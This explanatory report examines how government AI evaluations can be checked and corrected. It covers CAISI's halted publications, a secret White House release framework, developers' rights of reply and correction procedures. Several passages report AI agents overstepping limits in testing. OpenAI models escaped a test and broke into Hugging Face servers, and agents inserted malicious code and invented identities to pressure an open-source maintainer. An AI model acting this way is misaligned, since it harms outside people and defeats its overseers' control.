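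A zero-knowledge proof could show that the logs came from the named model, which a commitment doesn't do. It proves that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. A developer would publish a hash of its model's weights, then prove that a model with those weights had produced a given answer. Outsiders would not need to see the weights or trust the developer's server. They would have to trust the mathematics and the software, and someone would still have to confirm that the hashed model is the one customers use.

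The main obstacle is the time it takes to compute a proof. In 2024 the research system zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Newer systems may be faster, but the leading models are much larger, and an agent attacking a network can process tens of millions of tokens. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published an evaluation with such a proof. Even a perfect proof would show only that V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, not that PortBench marks correct programs as correct.

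## Secret release criteria and unpublished results

CAISI published V4 Pro's score on PortBench, so critics could dispute it. But in June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models, which would prevent outsiders from rechecking its findings. By August the White House had also finished rules for reviewing new models before release, and it kept those secret too.

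### The publication halt

The first reports of the halt all go back to a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June, which relied on unnamed sources, so they are not separate confirmations. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026) and *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) both credit the Journal. Senator Budd's office (2026) cites the same article in a letter of 26 June, which asks the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

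Gil and Hsiao also differ on what was ordered. Gil describes a pause while officials carried out the president's AI order of 2 June, prompted by fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hsiao describes an instruction to stop reporting on the capabilities of leading models. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

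Later reporting supports the basic claim. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the administration stopped the reports in June, although CAISI kept testing models. The Associated Press story published by ABC News in November adds that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

But CAISI still published some assessments. In July it released one of GLM-5.2 and another of Kimi K3, done jointly with UK AISI, and NIST later posted an item on GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.2 report can't have been written before the halt. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai released the model a day after the US government restricted Anthropic's models, which was several days after the Journal's article. NIST has also kept issuing guidance on how to test AI.

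The most likely explanation is that the halt covers American companies' models, while reports on Chinese models continue because the AI Action Plan calls for them. Officials may instead have lifted the halt in July and reimposed it before Congress started asking questions, but nobody has reported that.

If the first explanation is right, the public gets official findings on the models where it needs them least, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, but hardly anyone outside the developer can test an unreleased American model. The published record would also be lopsided, because it would cover the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail and include American models mainly as the stronger comparison.

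### Reporting to the White House

The claim that CAISI informally reports to the White House comes from two former officials, whom ABC News does not name. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

For anyone trying to correct an error, the worst part of the arrangement may be its informality. A normal chain of command leaves memos and signatures that let an investigator find out later who asked for a change to a report, but a phone call from the White House may leave no record.

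CAISI's staff also have recent reason to worry about displeasing the White House. Transformer reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director, partly because the administration dislikes Anthropic. This doesn't show that anyone has changed a test result. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law, which would at least give staff a statutory duty to cite when someone pressures them.

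### The release framework

The order of 2 June paired its classified cyber tests with a voluntary framework for "covered" models, which are those that cross the tests' threshold. The government could get such a model up to 30 days before other outsiders, and "trusted partners" could get it before the general public. The order does not say that the framework itself should be secret.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only participating companies would get the framework's details. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official who acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

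Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the White House's meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects their accounts. The framework reportedly applies to closed models with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define which capabilities are advanced or what counts as a risk. It excludes open models. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model. During the review, it stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees face limits on using it.

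The choice of trusted partners has commercial as well as security consequences. A bank with early access to a model good at finding software flaws can fix its own systems before attackers or competitors have the same tool. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. The government has not published the list of partners or the criteria for choosing them.

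### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent a Freedom of Information Act request to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House's science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. It asked for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority, both for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

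Protect Democracy asked the agencies to hurry because new models were already going through the review. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in federal court in Washington and asked the court to order them to produce the records by the end of the month. The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

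The answer came on 30 October, twelve weeks after the request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite the September agreement. The government did provide an index:

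| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 |

The four exemptions work as follows:

- Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security.
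- Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.
- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information.
- Exemption 5 protects privileged government communications, such as legal advice and internal debate before a decision.

Exemption 4 looks fairly strong for the 28 messages, because the government says it drew the names from AI companies' confidential customer lists. The claims for the framework look weaker. In August an official said it was unclassified, but in October the government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified it in between, which the rules sometimes allow even after a request has arrived, or the official may have been wrong. Exemption 5 also doesn't fit well, because the framework is a finished document that the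 White House has already gone over with companies, although the privilege for presidential communications can cover some final documents. The 2015 law mainly protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, so it doesn't obviously cover the government's own rules.

In the index, the only record the government cites for its legal authority is a draft written nine days before the president signed the order. None of the records listed appears to set out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

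No ruling on the exemptions had appeared by early December. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case that courts decide such disputes afresh, read the exemptions narrowly and make the agency justify its refusal. In practice, judges defer a good deal to officials on national security, but they can also read the records in private, and these are only seven pages long.

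### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June order against Anthropic's models is the clearest case of a release decision made for reasons the public couldn't examine. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the government cited national security. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never before used this export-control power on access to an AI model. Before Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, trusted partners whom the government did not name regained access to Mythos 5.

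The government published neither the order nor the evidence, so what the public knows comes largely from Anthropic's account. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have run its own tests on the model a few days before the order, but that its work had little influence. Transformer says the decision came out of a struggle between people the president listens to, including the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders.

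CAISI's test might have supported the order, contradicted it or been inconclusive. Without the result, an outsider can't tell whether the officials followed their own experts or ignored them.

### Criteria, methods, results and reasons

A government can keep secret the criteria for release, the method of testing, the result, and the reasons for the decision. The security argument for secrecy is much stronger for some of these than for others.

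The case for secrecy is weakest for the release criteria. If the exact threshold were public, a developer could train its model to score just below it, and a foreign government would learn which capabilities worry Washington most. But the companies best placed to game the framework have already seen it. The government could classify the precise cut-off and still publish the general standard. OpenAI similarly publishes what a model must be able to do to count as "Critical" for cybersecurity. An attacker learns nothing from a standard such as "can break into a hardened network without help". Without any public standard, a company that thinks it was wrongly held back cannot show it.

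Methods are harder to disclose, because published attacks can help attackers and published tasks can leak into training data. A National Security Agency benchmark might also rely on undisclosed software flaws known to the agency. These risks are a good reason to withhold the tasks and attacks, but not the number of attempts, the token budget or the type of scaffold, all of which CAISI has published for Chinese models.

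Whether to publish results is mostly a question of timing. News that a widely used model can be persuaded to write attack code helps criminals until the developer fixes the problem. But UK AISI published its Zero Energy result two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, without giving readers a way to repeat the attack. Protect Democracy points to another case, from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. If they can publish this much about a real attack within about six weeks, a general ban on publishing CAISI's results is hard to defend.

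Keeping results secret also lets companies choose what the public hears. Anthropic announced CAISI's good opinion of its safeguards, but a company with a bad result would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

The reasons for a decision may reveal an intelligence source or a company's secrets, but people need them to distinguish a security decision from a favour. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration has played companies off against each other and punished AI companies that displeased it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which it labelled a supply-chain risk, provides some support for this. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a California judge found no credible threat behind the label and called it retaliation for criticism. However, the law firm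 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel label under a different law.

A government can favour a company without falsifying a test result, for example by giving it an answer in three days and making another company with the same score wait thirty. A table listing each model, the dates its review began and ended, and the outcome would expose this without disclosing anything technical. The table would be safe to publish for any model already on the market.

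### Who could look on the public's behalf

When publication really is too dangerous, the best substitute is probably review by independent specialists with security clearances, who would read everything and publish what they can. They could read the 28 messages about trusted partners, for example, and report how many companies sought access, how many got it, and whether those turned away had met the same criteria. They could also say whether officials set the threshold before or after seeing a model's scores. They could report all of this without naming a customer or describing an attack.

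But few people have both a clearance and experience of testing advanced models, and many of them work for the developers or the agencies. The government can also withdraw a clearance, and holders usually have to submit their writing for official review before publication. The reviewers would therefore need the protections of the Six Cities reanalysis: an outside body to choose them, and a commitment in advance to publish everything that isn't confidential.

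Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, already have a legal right to their agencies' records. The Commerce Department's inspector general could find out who ordered the publication halt and whether anyone changed a CAISI report. Inspectors general are better placed to judge whether officials followed the rules than whether a benchmark was sound, though they could hire experts. But the framework sits in ONCD, part of the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general. Inspectors general also lack job security; President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

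Congressional committees can see classified material and demand explanations from officials. Budd's letter suggests that some in the president's party want CAISI to keep publishing. But a committee's interest depends on who chairs it, and members who find something wrong in a classified file usually can't tell the public what it was.

An unclassified summary would reach far more people. It could give the model version, the capability tested, the result in general terms, how confident the testers were and what they didn't test. But the agency would write it, and a summary can be accurate and still leave the wrong impression, as Anthropic's public figure for its research speed-up did. A cleared reviewer who has read the full report should therefore sign the summary or publish a dissent.

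Finally, the government could set a date for releasing the full result, perhaps 90 days after the model goes on sale, unless a senior official explains in writing why a specific part must stay secret. Security researchers often give software companies about that long to fix a flaw before publishing it. With a fixed date, officials could no longer keep a result secret by doing nothing. The release would help historians and later developers more than the company waiting for permission to release its model. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under a 90-day rule the evidence would have come out more than two months after the ban ended.

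## The evaluated developer's right to see and answer the findings

The June export order gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, which left no time to dispute the evidence. Few official evaluations are that urgent, so a testing body could normally show its findings to the developer before publishing them. EU law gives developers a right of reply before the European Commission fines them, while the United States and Britain rely on voluntary arrangements.

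### Why a reply helps, and how it can mislead

A developer usually knows better than anyone how its model should run. Suppose a tester accidentally leaves a model's reasoning mode off, and its mathematics score drops from 90% to 60%. The developer would probably notice at once, because the score is far below its own results. In a milder real case, GLM-5.2 did worse at mathematics without Z.ai's own prompt.

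Gaps between a developer's scores and the evaluator's are a good place to look for such mistakes. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI's 2025 evaluation found discrepancies with DeepSeek's figures, particularly in software engineering. CAISI's and DeepSeek's scores for V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified also differed. CAISI could have asked DeepSeek for its agent framework and run both agents on the same 50 tasks to see how much of the gap the framework explained.

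But a developer can also use an early look at the findings to get them softened. Industrial Bio-Test dropped the words "slightly tumorigenic" after a Monsanto manager objected to a draft. A company could also ask for repeated reruns while its model stays on sale.

Even accurate corrections can make a result less accurate. Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks and the grader credits it with 60 successes. Six of those are false, but the grader has also missed six real ones, so the total is right. The developer, which wants its model to look less dangerous, reads the transcripts and reports five of the false successes. The evaluator accepts all five corrections and the score falls to 55, although the model completed 60 tasks. The score is now wrong because nobody with access to the transcripts had a reason to look for missed successes. An evaluator that accepts such corrections should therefore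 also recheck a sample of the tasks graded as failures.

### The United States

CAISI's agreements with American developers provide for confidential feedback, which is not the same as a right to answer a draft report. The question may rarely arise, though, because CAISI probably no longer publishes reports on American models.

No public evidence shows whether CAISI offered DeepSeek or Z.ai a chance to comment. It published its V4 Pro evaluation within a month of the model's release, so any comment period must have been short. CAISI did use DeepSeek's recommended settings and Z.ai's mathematics prompt, but it could have taken both from public documents.

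The right to see and answer findings matters most when a report compares models. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with some safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help, so OpenAI probably had someone at CAISI to call about a faulty set-up. If only American developers can get such faults fixed, the comparison will favour American models even if nobody intends it to.

Before publishing its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI could have sent DeepSeek the settings, the scores and the transcripts from the public benchmarks, though it would have had to withhold the PortBench tasks. Some officials might not want to give a Chinese company advance notice of a national security finding, but that objection is weak here because CAISI was about to publish the finding anyway.

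### Britain

UK AISI published its disclosure policy in February 2024 under its old name (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The policy keeps details of the institute's methods confidential so that nobody can game its tests. The institute aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, subject to limits on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Companies get feedback with no guarantee that it is accurate, and remain responsible for their own release decisions. The policy gives them no right to see a draft or to have a reply published. In practice, UK AISI now discloses much more about its methods than the policy suggests.

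The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes two roles for an outside evaluator, independently verifying companies' claims and being a "constructive partner" that helps them improve. These roles can conflict, because a partner might deliver bad news privately when an independent checker would publish it.

UK AISI has published unfavourable results about companies it works with. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks slip malicious code into software that others rely on. But outsiders can't tell how many unfavourable results AISI has withheld. A public list of all completed evaluations would at least show how many remain unpublished.

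An incident in UK AISI's own testing shows how a developer's reply can work in public. The institute disclosed in August that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). According to SecurityBrief UK, UK AISI checked 122 runs across seven models, and 10 went beyond what the test allowed. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 violations and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm.

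OpenAI published its own account, which stressed that the test conditions "did not reflect ordinary deployment". UK AISI had already disclosed those conditions, namely internet access and disabled misuse filters. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in emphasis, and readers can compare them without either side having approved the other's wording. Anthropic could fairly ask how many of the 122 runs used Mythos 5, because a model run more often has more chances to misbehave.

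UK AISI also had a stake in this finding because it had designed the test that let the agents reach the internet. In such cases, the developers' account is also a check on the evaluator.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a much more formal procedure for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, runs it. The Act's own text, in the European Commission's *Article 92* and the European Commission's *Article 101*, sets out the main powers and rights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the details. A full case would go roughly like this:

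1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information under Article 91.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
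3. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its weights and source code, and can make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators do. It can also appoint independent experts to run the evaluation.
4. If it is considering a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings.
5. The developer can then see the documents those findings cite, with secrets redacted. It has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence.
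6. The Commission closes the case or imposes a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The second figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.)
7. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A developer can object to an appointed expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. That high bar keeps companies from vetoing experts they dislike. (The regulation cites the wrong paragraph at this point, which is a reminder that official texts need correcting too.)

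Article 94 also gives model developers the procedural rights that other companies have under EU market surveillance law. An online explainer, *Article 94*, summarises these as the right to know about a procedure, to present a view and to challenge the decision. In urgent cases, however, the Commission can order a model kept off the market before opening proceedings.

The 21-day reply lets a developer defend itself against a fine, but it isn't a scientific review of the evaluation. The implementing regulation sets no comment period for an evaluation that doesn't lead to preliminary findings, and it doesn't require the Commission to publish the evaluation or the developer's reply. A developer could therefore get a serious error corrected without the public learning about the error.

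A 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus amended parts of the AI Act, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes to Articles 92 or 101. The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

So far the Commission has publicly used only the first step. Its power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. The first formal requests date from 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients. In September a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

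The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

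Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The first dispute may be over whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' models were still in testing. No evaluation under Article 92 or fine under Article 101 had become public, so nobody yet knows how well the hearing works when a developer disputes a test result.

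A civil society letter that Uuk describes calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves, since the Act's most demanding duties rest on those declarations. A developer's right to answer the Commission's findings matters little if those findings are based only on the developer's own.

### People with no right of reply

The developer is rarely the only party with something to lose, and others who could help check a draft normally don't see it. Each developer whose model is in a comparison might spot a mistake, a company that builds products on a model may know how it fails in daily use, and independent researchers may have found the same fault in another test.

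The EU gives some parties other than the developer a limited role. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that any person or organisation can complain about suspected violations within the AI Office's exclusive remit. Whistleblowers and "downstream" companies, which build on someone else's model, have separate channels. If a downstream company's complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must hear that company's views before closing the case. The implementing regulation gives ordinary complainants no such right, and only the developer can see the file.

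This leaves a gap in protection when the Commission wrongly clears a dangerous model, which is when the public needs it most. The people who might suffer have no chance to reply and may not know that an evaluation took place. A developer whose model is wrongly suspected of being dangerous, by contrast, has lawyers, access to the file and 21 days to respond.

The open-source maintainer in UK AISI's incident is an example of someone exposed to a risk who also has evidence. The maintainer received the agents' messages and could say whether UK AISI described them accurately and whether the pressure was convincing. When a draft describes an identifiable outsider's experience, the evaluator should ask that person to check those passages.

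Consulting every user or rival in this way would be impractical. A better option is to give the draft to one or two outside reviewers at the same time as the developer and ask them to look for errors that favour the developer. For a finding that a model is safe, the reviewers could include a security researcher who has broken similar safeguards.

### Correcting facts but not editing conclusions

A simple compromise would let developers correct facts but not edit conclusions, and would publish their comments with the evaluator's replies. This would have worked well in the cases above. Monsanto could have argued against "slightly tumorigenic", but readers would have seen the phrase, the objection and the laboratory's answer. OpenAI could still have stressed UK AISI's unusual test conditions, but in the same document as the findings.

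The line between fact and conclusion is not always clear, however. Whether V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified is a question of fact, but how much weight PortBench deserves is a judgement, and the eight-month lag depends on both. Evaluators could avoid arguing over which is which by asking for evidence. If DeepSeek proved that the testing software had cut off its model's answers, CAISI would have to rerun the test and, if the lag changed, rewrite its conclusion. If DeepSeek merely preferred its own agent framework, CAISI would keep the score and publish the complaint with a reply.

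The evaluator should also publish a list of every change it made after the developer saw the draft. It could give a copy of the draft to an outside body before sending it to the developer, so that the list can be checked. Without that record, a developer could still privately persuade the evaluator to soften a sentence.

Delay is easier to control. UK AISI's October 2024 guidance estimates that its quickest tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Adding the EU's 21 days would more than double that, but five working days should be enough for the developer to spot a wrong setting. If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator should publish on schedule and add any reply later. It should publish urgent warnings without waiting for a reply.

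Two of the EU's confidentiality rules would be worth copying. A company that claims its information is secret can be required to supply a redacted version, with a short description of each piece it removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts working for the accused developer can see unredacted documents that the developer itself cannot see. On the same terms, an expert hired by DeepSeek could inspect PortBench for faulty tasks without passing the tasks on for use in training.

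Publishing comments may make companies more guarded, and some will send legal arguments when a short technical note would be more useful. A page limit would help. The harder problem is that CAISI and UK AISI need companies' permission to test unreleased models. A developer that dislikes a finding can hint that it won't share its next model, and no rule about comments can stop it. The EU can fine a developer that refuses access, so the same threat would be much weaker there.

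## Requests for correction and challenges in court

DeepSeek may never have seen a draft of CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation, but it could have asked for a correction afterwards. The Information Quality Act requires agencies to accept such requests, and NIST has a written procedure for them. A requester can expect a reasoned answer but will find it much harder to get anyone outside the agency to overrule it. According to ACUS, every attempt to have a court do so has failed.

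### The procedure at NIST

Any "affected person" may request a correction. NIST defines the term as anyone who uses, benefits from or is harmed by the information. That would cover DeepSeek, as well as an American company that builds on V4 Pro or a researcher who relies on the eight-month estimate. The definition does not exclude foreigners.

The requester bears the burden of proof and has to identify the information, explain how it affects them and specify which quality standard it fails to meet. If the information has passed formal, independent, external peer review, NIST presumes that it is objective, and the requester also has to rebut that presumption. CAISI has published no such review of the V4 Pro evaluation, so DeepSeek probably wouldn't face that presumption.

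A request then goes through these steps:

1. NIST's management office checks that the request is complete and forwards it to the chief of the division that published the information.
2. The division chief decides whether the request would show a breach of the standards if everything in it were true. If so, the chief investigates and decides whether to correct anything. There is no hearing.
3. NIST usually replies within 60 days and may not take more than 120 without the requester's agreement. It must answer each argument about data quality and give no opinions on policy.
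4. The requester has 30 days to appeal to NIST's Associate Director for Laboratory Programs. Nobody who took part in the first decision may work on the appeal, which usually takes another 60 days.

The division that did the work therefore decides first whether it contains a mistake. The appeal is meant to fix this, but it would currently work badly for CAISI because the head of NIST is also CAISI's acting director. The associate director deciding the appeal would be judging the work of a centre run by their own boss.

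Even a successful request may leave little public trace, because NIST can choose to make the correction by letter or telephone. It can also decline to consider a request if a correction "would serve no useful purpose", as with information that is valid only for a stated short time, such as atomic time. CAISI might say the same about a comparison of AI models, although it put no expiry date on the V4 Pro estimate. This ground for declining does not cover errors that keep recurring, which would include a mistake in how CAISI weights its benchmarks.

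The process is slow compared with the pace of AI development. If DeepSeek had filed on 1 May, the day CAISI published, and each party had taken all the time allowed, the appeal would have ended on 27 November. By then CAISI had reported on two newer Chinese models.

### Twenty years of requests

OMB's *Information Quality Act of 2000* (2025) summarises the requests for correction that agencies received between fiscal years 2003 and 2023. The notes to the data, OMB's *Information Quality Act Reporting Code and Analysis Repository*, put the total in the hundreds, or between 10 and 50 a year across the federal government. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported only about 35 substantive requests in the first year, though the Act's early critics had feared far more.

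Requests for correction are hard to count because some agencies reported every routine fix as a request under the Act. OMB left out 24,433 revisions to flood insurance maps, but it still thinks its totals for the first two years are too high and warns against reading trends into the figures.

Large regulatory agencies receive a large share of the requests. OMB sorts the outcomes into full correction, partial correction, no correction and "other", which mostly means the agency sent the requester to a different procedure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that most requests from 2010 to 2014 ended with no correction.

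This could mean that agencies are stubborn or that most requests are weak, and the totals don't show which. OMB's data on who makes requests are more suggestive. Professional societies made none from 2019 to 2023, although their members are well placed to spot a scientific mistake. Perhaps the societies prefer to publish a criticism, or doubt that a request is worth the effort.

No one is known to have filed a request for correction over an AI evaluation. NIST posts the requests it receives, and in July 2026 the latest year on its list was 2025, which seems to rule out a challenge to the V4 Pro evaluation in its first two months. A 2025 request could have concerned CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, but nothing public suggests that DeepSeek or anyone else filed one. The best guide to how such a request would go is therefore what happened to two requests on other subjects, one at the EPA and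 one at NIST.

### Denka and chloroprene

Denka Performance Elastomer owned the only American plant making neoprene, a synthetic rubber. The plant, in St. John the Baptist Parish, Louisiana, emitted chloroprene, which the EPA's IRIS programme had classified in 2010 as likely to cause cancer in humans. The programme's estimate implied that breathing 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre for a lifetime would add a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Denka Performance Elastomer, LLC* reports that monitors near the plant found chloroprene at up to 14 times the recommended level.

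Denka filed its first request in June 2017. The company argued that the EPA had based its estimate on mice, which process chloroprene differently from people, and that the resulting risk value was about 156 times too high, a figure it repeated in its appeal (Denka Performance Elastomer, 2018). If Denka was right, the level that carries a 1 in 10,000 risk would be about 31 micrograms rather than 0.2, and the plant's neighbours would face little risk.

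The EPA refused the request in January 2018, partly because it could not obtain the computer code for the model behind Denka's argument.

Denka appealed that July with a new, unpublished model. Kaltofen and Nachman (2018), in *Brief Response to Denka July 23, 2018 Request for Reconsideration #17002 Chloroprene*, objected that the company had quoted the EPA's peer reviewers out of context and had missed the deadline by about two weeks. EPA staff nevertheless spent two years helping Denka's consultants improve the model, then put it before an outside panel, which found many problems that needed fixing. In March 2021, Denka withdrew the appeal at the EPA's suggestion so that it could start again with new evidence (Denka Performance Elastomer, 2021).

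Denka submitted its second request in July 2021. EPA (2022) refused it eight months later, arguing that the company had presented new science but had not identified an error in the 2010 assessment. The agency's guidelines call for the "best available" science, which it takes to mean the best available at the time.

The EPA also calculated how much its cancer risk estimate would fall if Denka's model were right. The model covered only lung cancer, and lung tumours made up about 40% of the cancers in the mice, so around 60% of the original estimate would remain even if the human lung risk were zero. The EPA concluded that the model could lower the total by no more than half, whereas Denka expected a reduction of about a hundredfold.

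This calculation is much more useful than the argument about what counts as an error. It showed how little the dispute mattered even on Denka's assumptions, and Denka could check it. Denka disputed the estimate in its next appeal, claiming it was at least 35 times too high. A standard of "best available at the time" would let an agency keep using an outdated number for decades. CAISI could defend almost anything in the V4 Pro evaluation by saying that it was the best available in May 2026.

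EPA (2022) rejected that appeal in October, after a three-member panel met. The panel declined to consider several arguments that Denka had not made in its original request. By then, more than five years had passed since the company first complained. The Intercept (2022) argued that Denka had lost but had gained time. That is plausible, although a pending request doesn't legally stop an agency from acting on the disputed number.

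In February 2023 the government sued Denka under an emergency power in the Clean Air Act, and in May 2024 the EPA issued a rule with stricter limits on chloroprene. The next administration dropped the suit in March 2025. The Justice Department said this was part of ending the use of "environmental justice" in enforcement and did not claim that the risk estimate was wrong. *Denka fined over waste violations at Louisiana plant* (Guillén, 2026) describes the plant as currently shuttered.

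### World Trade Center 7

NIST's own procedure was tested in an unusual case in 2020. World Trade Center 7, a 47-storey building, collapsed on 11 September 2001 although no aircraft had hit it. NIST investigated and reported in 2008 that debris from one of the Twin Towers had started fires inside, and that the heat had made the steel structure fail. A group called Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth believes that someone had planted explosives, a theory with very little support among structural engineers.

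The group Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth filed its *Request for Correction Under the Data Quality Act to NIST’s Final Report* (2020) together with 88 architects and engineers and ten relatives of people killed on 9/11. The request listed eight alleged faults, five in NIST's computer simulations and three in its handling of evidence about explosions.

NIST answered all eight. For example, the requesters complained that NIST had ignored steel stiffeners on a girder whose failure began the collapse. NIST acknowledged leaving them out of its preliminary analysis. But that analysis used loads and temperatures at least twice as high as those in the main simulation, and even then the parts of the girder that the stiffeners protect did not deform, so adding the stiffeners would have made no difference.

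That is a good answer, and an AI testing body could give a similar one. If DeepSeek complained about a token limit, CAISI could report that V4 Pro had done no better with twice as many tokens.

But the requesters could not test the answer, because NIST had not released its model of the collapse, which Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth (2021) called a "black box". The requesters could ask for the files under the Freedom of Information Act, but a court had already let NIST withhold investigation data whose release its director thought could endanger public safety. This is a problem even if the request was hopeless, because a requester with a strong case would have met the same refusal.

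NIST also missed its 120-day deadline, which ran out on 13 August 2020. Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth (2020) reported that NIST had finished its reply by then, but that the Commerce Department was still reviewing it. NIST refused the request on 28 August. The appeal, which should usually take 60 days, took about nine months and also failed. OMB could also cause such delays, because it wants to see draft replies too, a step that NIST accepted in 2019.

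The requesters then sued. The case ended in October 2023, three and a half years after the original request, and neither court considered why the building fell.

### Why courts rarely review a report

Court challenges to federal agencies are usually brought under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that lets courts set aside unreasonable agency decisions. Challenges to scientific reports tend to fail before the judge considers the science.

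One obstacle is standing, which requires the person suing to have suffered a concrete injury that the agency caused and a court could remedy. The World Trade Center requesters claimed that NIST had deprived them of accurate information. In *Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth v. Raimondo* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that this counts as an injury only if a law requires the agency to disclose the information, and that the Information Quality Act does not. Another law required NIST to report on the likely cause of the collapse, but NIST had done so, and the law did not require it to reach the conclusion the requesters preferred. The money they had spent on a rival study did not count as an injury either.

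The plaintiffs also alleged that NIST had broken its own rules for handling requests. In a footnote to *Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth v. Raimondo* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that such a procedural error doesn't give anyone standing without some underlying harm. The 120-day limit is therefore nearly unenforceable by anyone who can't show a concrete harm.

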